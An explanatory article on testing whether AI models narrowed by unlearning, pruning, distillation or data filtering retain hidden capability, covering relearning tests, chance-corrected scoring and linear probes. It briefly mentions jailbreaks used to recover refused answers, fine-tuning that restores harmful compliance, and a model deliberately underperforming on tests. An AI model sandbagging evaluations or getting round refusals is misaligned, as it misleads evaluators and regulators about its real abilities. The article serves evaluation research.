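# Testing narrowed AI models for residual general capability through relearning and probing

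## What does it mean to claim that an AI model is narrow?

A narrowness claim is a developer's statement that an AI model lacks useful ability outside its permitted task and that nobody can easily add it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a model or system designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, and gives a chess-playing program as one example. The claim is trivial for such a program because it never had abilities in other fields, such as chemistry. To make a narrowed model, the developer starts with a general model that can translate, program and answer exam questions, then removes the abilities outside the permitted task. Some of those abilities may survive. Residual capability is ability outside the permitted task that remains in the model's weights, whether or not the model's outputs show it. Testing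 a narrowness claim means looking for residual capability and measuring how easily anyone could bring it back into use.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, give two motives for narrowing. A coding assistant carries a lot of knowledge that its users never need, so a smaller specialised model could be more efficient. It could also be safer, with fewer dangerous capabilities and behaviour that is easier to verify. Regulation is another motive. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) note in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the EU's AI Act puts distinct obligations on providers of general-purpose AI. They also argue that a task-specific system gives evaluators a clear target, a bounded set of inputs, and results that others can reproduce. They do not extend this to a general-purpose model fine-tuned for a single task,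 which they still count as general-purpose because it relies on an internal representation that can serve many tasks.

### How a model holds what it has learned

Most of the relevant experiments concern large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and predict how it continues. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into numbers. Those numbers pass through layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, which training adjusts. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, so they store whatever the model has learned. Activations are the numbers the nodes produce while the network processes a particular input, so they differ with every prompt. At the end, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token.

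Bengio and colleagues describe pretraining as feeding a network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. Because pretraining is so expensive, developers have good reason to cut down an existing model instead of training a new one. But fine-tuning is much cheaper, so someone else may be able to restore what the developers removed.

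Developers narrow models in five main ways. Refusal training fine-tunes the model to answer unwanted questions with a stock reply such as "I don't know". Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge or skills, often by reversing the usual training objective on the unwanted material. Pruning deletes parts of the network, ideally those that contribute least to the permitted task. Distillation trains a second, usually smaller model to match the general model's output probabilities on examples of the permitted task. Data filtering removes chosen material from the dataset before training so that the model never learns it.

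In *SoK*, a review of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods intended to remove knowledge from methods that leave it in place and restrict the model's outputs. Refusal training is in the second group. The evidence they review suggests that many methods intended to remove knowledge may in practice suppress it instead.

### A model that should write only Python

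Suppose a developer has a general model with 7 billion parameters, the learned numbers (mostly weights) that make up the model. The developer narrows it to writing code in the programming language Python and announces that it can do nothing else of use. A tester then gives the narrowed model chemistry questions with four options each, on which blind guessing scores 25%. The general model scored 60% on these questions, and the narrowed one scores 25%.

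The permitted task comes from Michaud and colleagues, who tried to make small language models specialised in Python files. They did not test the models outside Python, which they list as a limitation. The models are therefore narrow in purpose, but we can't tell from that work how narrow they are in ability. In the hypothetical case, chemistry represents everything outside Python, because it is easy to mark and a Python programmer seldom needs it.

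### Three claims of rising strength

The developer who points to the 25% might be making any of these claims:

1. The model does not show chemistry ability.
2. Its weights do not hold chemistry ability.
3. Nobody can cheaply give it chemistry ability.

An out-of-domain evaluation, which tests a model on tasks outside the permitted one, directly tests whether the model shows the ability. The score of 25% is evidence that it does not, at least for these questions in this format. The format can greatly affect the result. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an experiment in which models that had gone through unlearning were asked for facts such as the name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date. When given the standard wording of the answer with only the name left to fill in, the models produced the supposedly forgotten name about 90% of the time, because unlearning had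 mostly suppressed the wording rather than the fact.

Some designs only restrict access to a model's capabilities and don't try to remove them. *No More, No Less* (2026) proposes "least-privilege" language models, in which a control mechanism decides, for each request, which internal computations a user can reach. If the same model is to serve another user with wider permissions, it must still contain the computations that the first user can't reach. This may be sensible for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it doesn't justify calling the weights narrow.

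*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to examine whether the weights hold the ability. It divides the model into a backbone, which builds the internal representations, and a decoder, which turns them into output. It then bounds the information about a removed fact in the output and in the internal representations. The information visible in the output can become very small if the decoder grows insensitive to it. The information left in the internal representations depends only on the backbone and stays above zero whatever happens to the decoder, so training that changes only the decoder cannot erase it.

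*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows the same effect in small networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. The researchers trained the output side of these networks to stop reproducing one feature. In one class of the networks, resetting a bias (a constant added before the output) to its saved value was enough to restore detection of the feature. This toy experiment does not show how often the same thing happens in a 7-billion-parameter model, but it does show that a network can stop reproducing a feature without losing it.

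Testers usually look inside a model with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the model's activations. In the Python case, the tester would run true and false chemistry statements through the narrowed model, record the activations, and check whether the probe can tell true from false on statements it wasn't trained on. Fine-tuning provides a different kind of evidence. According to *Erase or Hide?* (2025), when unlearning is superficial, retraining on part of the removed material can bring back removed knowledge that was absent from the retraining data. If a model regains facts that the new data neither contained nor implied, those facts were most likely in the weights all along.

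The claim about cost needs a relearning test. The tester fine-tunes the narrowed model on chemistry and plots its score against the amount of fine-tuning, which gives a relearning curve. From the curve the tester reads off the recovery cost, the data or computation needed to bring the ability back to a stated level, say the original 60%. This claim asks for more than empty weights. A model might hold no chemistry whatever and still pick it up quickly from a textbook, in which case the developer would be right about the weights and wrong about the cost. (The ordering is not strict logic: a method might conceivably lock an ability away so well that it stayed in the weights and was expensive to recover.)

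*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unlearning methods, uses a similar scale. At the lowest level, behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the unwanted outputs under ordinary prompting. At the next level, the internal representations are weakened. At the top level, "true forgetting", the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the removed data. None of the three families of methods in the survey reaches the top level. Shankar and colleagues treat true forgetting as a defence that would hold even against someone with full access to the weights. This is right for someone trying to extract old knowledge, but it overstates the protection against someone who can fine-tune the model, because a model that never saw chemistry would be at the top level however fast it could learn the subject.

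### Excluding one domain, permitting one task

Showing that a model knows "no virology" takes quite different evidence from showing that it knows "only Python". Most experiments test something like the first claim. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used a classifier to find and remove medical content from a pretraining corpus, then trained models on what was left. The goal was to make medical ability as low as possible while keeping neighbouring abilities, such as biology, close to normal. Medicine was a proxy for dangerous capabilities, because the models were too small to give a signal on those directly. An experiment like this can show how much medical ability is missing, but it doesn't test whether the model can do something unrelated, such as draft a contract.

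The standard definition of successful unlearning has the same structure. Ren and colleagues define the ideal as a model retrained on all of the original data except a "forget set", and judge an unlearning method by how closely the resulting model's output probabilities approach those of the ideal. This works when somebody can specify the forget set. A claim that a model is narrow specifies only the permitted task, and so rules out ability in medicine, law, Portuguese, and many other areas that no one has thought to list. A useful ability in any one of them refutes the claim, but failures like the 25% in chemistry, however many there are, don't show that the model would also fail in a field no one has tested.

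The closest real case to the Python model comes from Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*. They specified only what to keep, in one set of experiments medicine, and tried to remove everything else. Their method has the model generate varied text of its own and then trains it to predict that text badly, pushing its output towards a uniform distribution in which every token is equally likely. At the same time it trains the model normally on medical instructions. Training drives down a weighted sum of two quantities:

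loss = λ × forgetting loss + (1 − λ) × retention loss

where λ sets the balance and was 0.6 for most of their models. The largest had 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy on general tests changed as follows.

| Test | Guessing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 44.2% | 23.1% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25% | 76.3% | 47.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25% | 46.2% | 30.1% |
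| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 25% | 59.6% | 35.4% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 50% | 77.3% | 64.2% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | about 0% | 71.3% | 0.4% |

A tester who ran only MMLU would have concluded that the model had no outside knowledge left, even though it scored nearly twice the guessing rate on ARC-Easy. Sasaki and colleagues found that many of the general inputs that escaped forgetting were close to medicine, such as science questions involving health or biology. Similarly, a model narrowed to Python would probably keep the most knowledge in fields near programming, perhaps mathematics or logic, which a test of chemistry alone would miss.

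Sasaki and colleagues' narrowed model needed little fine-tuning to regain some harmful capabilities. After they fine-tuned it on 400 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from almost nothing to about 40%. They conclude that the harmful capabilities had been "suppressed rather than fully erased", and recommend the method for settings in which nobody fine-tunes the model afterwards. That condition is reasonable for a hospital's internal tool, but nobody can enforce it for a model whose weights anyone can download.

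### Knowledge and general ability

So far "ability" has covered two things that tests can distinguish. One is particular knowledge, such as the molar mass of table salt, and the other is general ability, which includes reasoning, following instructions and learning a new task quickly from a few examples. Removing the knowledge is not always effective if the general ability remains. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) points to studies in which models reconstructed a removed fact through another chain of reasoning. A model that has lost the molar mass of salt can still calculate it if it knows the atomic masses of sodium and chlorine and can add them.

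General ability is also harder to remove cleanly. *SCALPEL* (2026) tried to remove 24 abilities, one at a time, from a model with about 1 billion parameters. Targeting translation lowered accuracy on that task from 82.5% to 57.5% and barely changed perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text (11.12 before, 11.05 after). Targeting language generation lowered accuracy from 100% to 77.8% and raised perplexity to 50.60. The paper attributes this to generation relying on circuitry that many abilities share.

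A Python model needs that sort of circuitry because it has to read a request in English and plan a program that meets it. When Sasaki and colleagues trained models from random weights on only the material to be kept, the models never acquired basic language and scored close to zero. This suggests that a useful narrowed model owes part of its usefulness to broad training.

How much of that breadth has to stay is an open question, which Michaud and colleagues frame as a choice between two pictures of intelligence. If a general model is a large collection of separate, task-specific circuits, a developer could in principle keep the ones for Python and discard the others. If its competence comes from a single unified algorithm, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be very hard to make. The second picture would also weaken claims of narrowness, because a developer could remove every fact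 of chemistry and still be left with a model that learns well. The better that model was at Python, the less fine-tuning it might need to relearn chemistry.

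## What can a poor score outside the permitted task show?

An out-of-domain evaluation is usually the easiest way to test a claim that a model is narrow, since the tester only has to send the model questions and mark the answers. A good score refutes the claim, but a poor score is evidence that an ability is missing only to the extent that the test would have detected the ability if the model had it.

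### Choosing the tasks

The developer of the Python model claims that it can do nothing else of use, so the tester needs a list of everything else to sample from. No complete list exists. In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) looked for ways to count the distinct tasks a system can do and found several partial lists. O*NET, a database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements, grouped into about 300 broader work activities. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks. These lists go out of date as new tasks appear, and their entries overlap. For example, O*NET has separate tasks for "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them.

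Drawing tasks at random from such a list stops either side from picking convenient ones. But few of the tasks drawn will be close to the permitted task, where Sasaki and colleagues found much of the surviving ability. For the Python model, the tester should therefore add a second sample from nearby fields, such as mathematics, logic and other programming languages, and report the two results separately.

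Ready-made benchmarks also leave some abilities untested. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 kinds of demand. Most of the benchmarks did not require spatial reasoning, or working out what other people believe and want. If a narrowed model kept both abilities, a tester using those benchmarks would probably never notice.

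Testers should give the original general model the same test. If it fails too, the questions are too hard or badly worded, and testers can't learn anything about the narrowing from the narrowed model's failure.

### Marking the answers

If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance, where chance is the score from blind guessing alone. Rearranging gives the usual correction for guessing:

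*k* = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Sasaki and colleagues' medical model scored 47.9% on ARC-Easy, where chance is 25%, and 64.2% on PIQA, where chance is 50%. The raw scores are 16 points apart, but corrected for chance they are 31% and 28%, so the model had kept about as much ability on one benchmark as on the other.

Models can often guess better than chance, though. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model to pick the right answer without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, 87% on HellaSwag, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with ten options, where chance is 10%. The medical model may therefore have kept its 35.4% on HellaSwag without any knowledge of how the texts continue.

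Shortcuts like these work against an honest developer, because they make a model seem to have knowledge it lacks. They also make a score of exactly 25% slightly suspicious. A model that can still read the options might be expected to pick up a few of the cues, whereas a model that always answers A will score about 25% whatever it knows.

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question isn't always using a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a check in which a model answers from the options and then guesses what the question was. If the model reconstructs the real question, it has in effect answered that question, and the tester can count this as knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) dealt with shortcuts more directly in *Deep Ignorance*, where they tested models trained on filtered data. They took a biology test, removed the questions that a model could answer by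 shortcut, which left 868, and added a version that shows no options.

Changing the marking scheme can also deter guessing. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) lists negative marking, elimination of wrong options one at a time, and probability scoring, in which the model states its confidence in each option. Probability scoring looks the most useful here because it can reveal partial knowledge that a single chosen letter would not show. However, all three schemes reward a model for identifying gaps in its own knowledge, and narrowing might have damaged that ability as well.

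In what Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, the model writes its own answer without seeing any options, and a second model checks it against a reference answer. They tested answer matching and multiple choice on hard mathematics problems, measuring how well each agreed with a rule-based checker. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, answer matching scored 0.97 and multiple choice 0.26. Most of the errors in multiple choice came from crediting the model with problems it could not solve without the options.

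Free-form answers are the better measure of what a model can produce, but they can be too strict for testing a claim of narrowness, because a model may recognise the right answer without being able to compose it. A tester looking for residual capability should therefore use both free-form and multiple-choice questions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer and counted the most probable as its choice, so the model did not have to compose an answer or pick a letter. The filtered models still scored around chance on the removed subject, which is better evidence of missing knowledge than a failure to print the right letter.

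The tester can also put a few worked examples before the real question to show the model what form of answer to give. The examples must not supply the knowledge under test, because O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which lacked the dangerous biology, could still use it when the prompt provided it. For a chemistry test, a separate run with a textbook page in the prompt would measure whether the model can use chemistry it is given.

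### The Joint Research Centre framework

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) sets out how to decide from test results whether a model meets the EU AI Act's legal definition of general-purpose. It is one of six studies by outside experts that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, released in October 2025 to inform the Act. The study tested no narrowed models, but it shows what a tester would have to decide, because it covers every step from choosing which abilities to test to reaching a verdict.

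The protocol has four steps:

1. Specify the model, the kinds of input and output it handles, and any tools it may use, such as web search.
2. Exclude models that cannot take instructions for varied tasks, whether as text, as speech or through a few demonstrations.
3. Measure the model's ability in each of four cognitive domains.
4. Combine the four scores and compare the result with a threshold.

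Burden and colleagues chose the domains from a list of 14 that draws on the psychology of human intelligence, and they accept that a different selection might be defensible. Attention and search is the ability to find relevant information in a stream of data. Comprehension and compositional expression covers understanding and producing language. Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction is the ability to generalise from examples or learn from instructions. Quantitative and logical reasoning covers work with numbers, rules and inferences.

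The measurements use ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou and colleagues developed. A language model rates every question from 0 to 5+ on each kind of demand, following a written rubric with examples. A puzzle about which As must be Es, given that all As are Bs, some Bs are Cs and so on, might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. On a sample of questions, the model's ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five human raters.

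The tester then runs the model on the questions and plots its success rate against the demand level, one domain at a time. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. The tester discards any question that makes a higher demand in another domain, so that other difficulties don't distort the curve. When Zhou and colleagues measured the natural-science knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this filter left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions, and the model's ability was 4.3.

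The discarding rule may give misleading scores for a narrowed model, because narrowing is meant to produce uneven abilities. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives the example of a model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, and 1 in natural sciences. If a question is at level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, the model will probably fail because it lacks the natural science. The method counts this as a failure in formal science and leaves the question out of the natural-science score.

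The levels also need a meaning outside the test. Burden and colleagues propose calibrating them against people, so that about 1 person in 10 could answer a level 1 question and 1 in 1,000 a level 3 question. Measuring this directly is impractical near the top of the scale, since level 5 would take around 100,000 people to observe a single success, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) have since tried using a language model to estimate the whole world's success rate from results for particular groups, such as schoolchildren in international tests. In its post, the Policy Lab judges that extrapolation too fragile to rely on for now.

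The levels are easier to interpret than a percentage, even when uncalibrated. For most fields of knowledge, level 2 corresponds to middle school and level 4 to an undergraduate course. A regulator could understand a claim such as "chemistry no better than level 2", and a tester could check it.

None of the four domains is a field of knowledge. ADeLe has five scales for knowledge, but Burden and colleagues leave them out when judging whether a model is general-purpose. A model narrowed to Python could lose all its knowledge of chemistry, law and medicine and still count as general-purpose because it reads, learns and reasons well. That may be right for their purpose, because general ability makes a model adaptable. A tester checking a claim that a model is narrow would want to include the knowledge scales as well.

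### How much the mean and the threshold matter

Burden and colleagues compare three ways of averaging the domain scores *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

- arithmetic mean = (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) / 4
- geometric mean = (*a* × *b* × *c* × *d*)^(1/4)
- harmonic mean = 4 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)

The arithmetic mean lets a strong domain make up for a weak one. The geometric mean allows less of this, and the harmonic mean less still. Burden and colleagues computed all three for 15 language models, using ADeLe levels without the human calibration, and the choice of mean hardly mattered. GPT-4o scored 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84. The threshold mattered much more. Eight of the 15 models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5, whichever mean is used. Burden and colleagues favour a threshold of about 4.0 and say GPT-4o passes it, although by their own figures it falls just short.

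The means agree because these models have fairly even abilities, which narrowed models may not have. The table gives three invented profiles to judge against a threshold of 3.0.

| Profile | Attention | Comprehension | Learning | Reasoning | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong in one domain, middling elsewhere | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.13 | 2.97 | 2.86 |
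| Strong in one domain, poor elsewhere | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Weak in one domain, strong elsewhere | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.50 | 2.60 | 1.50 |

The first model counts as general-purpose under the arithmetic mean but not under the other two formulas. The second fails under all three, so the choice of formula doesn't affect the classification of a model that really is poor outside one domain. The third profile should worry a regulator most, because the harmonic mean puts a capable model with one damaged domain far below the threshold.

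Burden and colleagues describe the geometric and harmonic means as the cautious options, which is true if the worry is wrongly calling a model general-purpose. When a developer claims that a model is narrow, the worry is wrongly accepting that claim, and with these means the developer could get the result it wants by degrading a single ability. They also discuss a simpler rule that counts a model as general-purpose if it reaches the threshold in at least three of the four domains. With a threshold of 3.0, that rule would classify the third model as general-purpose but not the first two, which seems sensible in all three cases.

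### What zero successes establish

Suppose the tester gives the Python model 300 free-response chemistry problems and it solves none. Its true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)^300. This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%.

Medical researchers use the same reasoning for side effects that never appear in a trial. Under the rule of three, if none of *n* patients has the side effect, the upper bound on its rate is 3/*n* at 95% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule as a regulatory requirement in drug safety, so regulators have experience with such claims. For confidence above 95%, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more general formula. At 99%, the bound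 after 300 failures rises from 1% to about 1.5%.

The bound applies only to the kind of task sampled. If the 300 problems came evenly from five subjects, each subject had 60 trials and its own bound is about 5%. Drawing 300 tasks at random from O*NET's 19,500 would give a bound of 1% for the whole list, but that 1% is 195 tasks, which could all belong to one occupation. The trials must also be independent, so 30 problems in ten wordings each do not count as 300 trials.

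Multiple-choice questions make the bound much weaker. A model that guesses every answer will get about 75 of 300 four-option questions right, and a model that can answer a few without guessing will score almost the same. With exactly 75 right, the 95% upper bound on the share of questions the model can answer without guessing is roughly 6%. Lowering this bound to 1% would take about 9,000 questions.

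Whether a 1% success rate is low enough depends on the use. If a person can easily check an answer and try again, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. The same rate is close to useless for advice that nobody can check.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns readers not to conclude from "zero events detected" that a treatment is harmless without first asking how thorough the detection methods were. The arithmetic assumes that a model with the ability would have shown it at its true rate, but a model may fail 300 times because the tester used poor methods.

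### Why an able model can score badly

A poor score can mean that the model has the ability but the test does not bring it out, which evaluators call under-elicitation. Weak prompting is a common cause. Uuk and colleagues point out that even a model's creators may not know all its abilities, since some appear only with a particular kind of input. They cite AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on OpenAI's early large language model GPT-3. Players found prompts that let them use GPT-3's other capabilities. A tester who had tried only ordinary moves in the game would have concluded that the model was narrow.

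Small changes in wording can also matter, as with the author names that resurfaced in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. Uuk and colleagues mention research in which adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt improved language models' results.

A model can score poorly because it answers in the wrong format, even if it has the knowledge being tested. Given a chemistry question with four options, the Python model might reply with a line of code that prints the letter C. Even if C is correct, whether through knowledge or a guess, a program that expects a bare letter will mark the reply wrong. The tester can avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, or by putting the question in the form the model was trained for. For example, the tester could request a Python function that returns the molar mass of any compound, which the model can't write correctly without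 knowledge of atomic masses.

Refusal can look like ignorance too, especially after refusal training. The tester should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a refusal is not a failed attempt. If the model refuses 250 of the 300 problems and gets the other 50 wrong, the tester has only 50 trials, and the upper bound on the model's success rate is about 6%. That bound applies only to the kind of problem the model attempted.

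The Joint Research Centre framework deals with some of this. Burden and colleagues would repeat the test with reworded questions and small formatting changes, and check whether any questions had leaked into the training data. They would also fix the prompt format in advance so that results can be compared between models. A fixed format is fair when the models are all ordinary chatbots, but narrowing may have changed which prompts work. A tester looking for residual capability should try many prompts on one set of questions, choose the best, and report its score on a fresh set.

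Their second step excludes models that cannot take instructions, because nobody can use such a model for a wide variety of tasks. That is reasonable for a model as it stands, but much less so for weights that anyone can download and fine-tune. If narrowing had damaged little except the ability to follow instructions, the protocol would exclude the model as not general-purpose before anyone had measured its other abilities.

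A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case its score would not reflect its ability. Better prompting reduces the other risks but does not remove them, since fine-tuning can succeed where every prompt has failed. A low score also does not show how much fine-tuning would be needed to restore performance. Two models that both score 25% in chemistry may need very different amounts to return to 60%.

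## What can a probe of the model's internal activations show?

A model that fails every chemistry problem may still contain some knowledge of chemistry, so a tester with access to the weights can look for it with a linear probe. If the probe separates true chemistry statements from false ones, the tester still has to rule out other explanations, such as the wording of the statements or the probe's own training.

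### How to build a linear probe

The tester might start with 2,000 short statements, half of them true ("Sodium chloride dissolves in water") and half false ("Sodium chloride dissolves in petrol"). The tester then runs each statement through the narrowed model and records each layer's activations at the last token. In a typical model with 7 billion parameters, each layer gives about 4,000 numbers per statement.

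The probe is usually a logistic regression, which turns those numbers into a probability *p* that the statement is true:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the probe's list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The term *w*·*h* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. If *w*·*h* + *b* is 0, the probability *p* is 50%, and if it is 2, *p* is 88%. Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that *p* is high for true statements and low for false ones. The model's own weights stay fixed.

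The tester trains the probe on 1,500 statements and measures its accuracy on the other 500, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, give or take about 4 points. Accuracy on the training statements is uninformative because a probe with 4,000 weights can fit almost any labelling of 1,500 statements, even a random one.

The held-out statements should also differ in subject from the training ones. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) looked for signs that a model had memorised particular passages, such as software licences. A probe trained to separate one memorised passage from one paraphrase scored 100% on every model just by detecting the words. Rupa and Andy therefore trained the probe on several passages and tested it on one left out of training. Someone testing a model's knowledge of chemistry could similarly train the probe on statements about acids and test it on statements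 about metals.

Testers need a separate probe for each layer. The earliest layers mostly reflect which words are in the statement, so a signal that grows stronger in deeper layers is better evidence of something the model has learned. But with many layers to choose from, the best one can score well by chance. With seven passages, Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels 200 times and each time took the highest accuracy from five layers, counting any score below 50% as 100% minus that score. About one shuffle in twenty reached 92.9%. A tester should therefore choose the layer using one set of statements and report its accuracy on another.

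### Checking that the signal comes from the model

One control is to repeat the procedure on a network of the same design with random weights. This network has learned no chemistry, so any success shows how much the probe can infer from the statements alone. Rupa and Andy measured how much more accurately a probe could separate memorised passages from paraphrases than two sets of paraphrases from each other. Averaged over the layers, this margin was 32.3 percentage points in a trained model with 70 million parameters and 18.8 points in a random one, so almost three-fifths of the average effect did not depend on training. The random network's margin was largest in the first layer and disappeared by the last, whereas the trained model's margin peaked at 64.3 points in the fourth of its six layers. The evidence of memorisation therefore came from the deeper layers.

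Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, dealt with the possibility that the probe has learned the answers itself. They worked on grammar, where a probe might learn from its training data that "walk" is a verb and then score well whenever "walk" came up again, even if the activations held no grammar. Their remedy is a control task. The tester gives each word a random label, uses that label wherever the word appears, and trains a second probe on the result. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so success on them should come from memorisation alone. The difference between the two scores is the selectivity:

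selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In the chemistry case, suppose the tester writes 400 statements, some true and some false, in five wordings each, then trains the probe on some wordings and tests it on others. For the control task, the tester labels each statement by coin toss and gives all five wordings the same label. The results below are invented.

| Layer | True or false | Coin toss | Selectivity |
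|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 88% | 81% | 7 points |
| 20 | 84% | 58% | 26 points |

Layer 20 is the better evidence. Layer 8 has the higher accuracy, but a probe there does almost as well on coin tosses, so memorisation could explain most of its success. Hewitt and Liang found a real case like this in ELMo, an early language model. Its first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech, but its second was substantially more selective. If the tester keeps all five wordings of a fact out of training, memorised answers no longer help, and no probe can beat 50% on the coin tosses.

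Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on a real task and on a control task with random labels, can be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe scored about 94.3% on parts of speech and 74.5% on the control task. The gap of 19.8 points made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe, since activations that clearly identify each word would also make random labels easier to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real language, because a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, always has one label in a control task, so pure memorisation is the best strategy.

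A tester who suspects that a probe relies on a specific shortcut can design a control for it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predicted which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help recover the right answer. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes still beat their controls. For chemistry, the tester could shuffle labels only among statements of the same length or about the same substance.

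Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found that probe accuracy is often similar for trained and random networks, and for real and random labels. They propose measuring how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. One way is to send the first 100 labels at one bit each, train a probe on them, use its predictions to compress the next 100, retrain it on all 200, and so on. A label to which the probe gave probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0.15 bits at 90% and 3.3 bits at 10%. Without a probe, 2,000 labels would take 2,000 bits. If probes on two layers both end at 85% accuracy, but one gets there after 100 statements and the other after 1,500, the first gives a much shorter message. Description length therefore reflects both how accurate the probe became and how much training it needed.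 This is a little like measuring how much retraining a model needs to recover a capability, except that the probe is trained instead of the model.

None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information. To test that, the tester can remove it and see what happens, which researchers call ablation. If *ŵ* is the probe's list of weights scaled to length 1, the tester replaces the activations *h* with

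*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*ŵ*)*ŵ*

and lets the model carry on. If its chemistry answers get worse, the information mattered. The tester should do this on the original general model, because a narrowed model that already scores 25% has nothing to lose.

When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction in the fourth layer, the margin there fell from 64.3 points to 16.1, but the model still recited the memorised passages almost as well, with the average probability of each token falling by about 11% at most. Later layers partly rebuilt the signal. The probe had detected a real sign of memorisation, but recitation did not depend on it much. An ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret, though, because the model may hold the same information in another form.

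### Knowledge that remains when the answers stop

A probe can recover answers that a model has been trained to refuse to give. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, asked three chat models for numbers they often refuse to provide, such as the average IQ in a country or an occupation. They got answers by using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round refusal training. They then gave the models a harmless sentence saying that a document describes the country or occupation, and trained linear probes to predict the jailbroken answers from the activations. For the IQ of countries, the correlation between the predictions and the answers exceeded 0.8 in every model, where 1 would be perfect. The probes did much worse on political figures and invented names. The jailbroken answers may be false or meaningless, so the experiment tests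 whether probes can predict what a model would say if it stopped refusing, not whether the model knows the truth.

Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the base versions of the chat models and found that these probes sometimes worked on the chat models too. The same approach could help test a narrowed model. The tester would train a probe on the original general model, which can answer chemistry questions, and apply it unchanged to the narrowed one. If the probe still worked, narrowing had probably left that part of the model's representation in place. If it failed, the representation might only have changed form, and the tester would need to train a new probe.

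Models can hold facts they don't express even when nobody has tried to remove them. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models whose public training data let them check which facts the models had seen. For rare facts, they report 84% separability inside the model but only 54% accuracy in its answers, a gap that was smaller in larger models. A tester should therefore probe the original model as well, because a gap between probe results and answers in the narrowed model may have existed before the narrowing.

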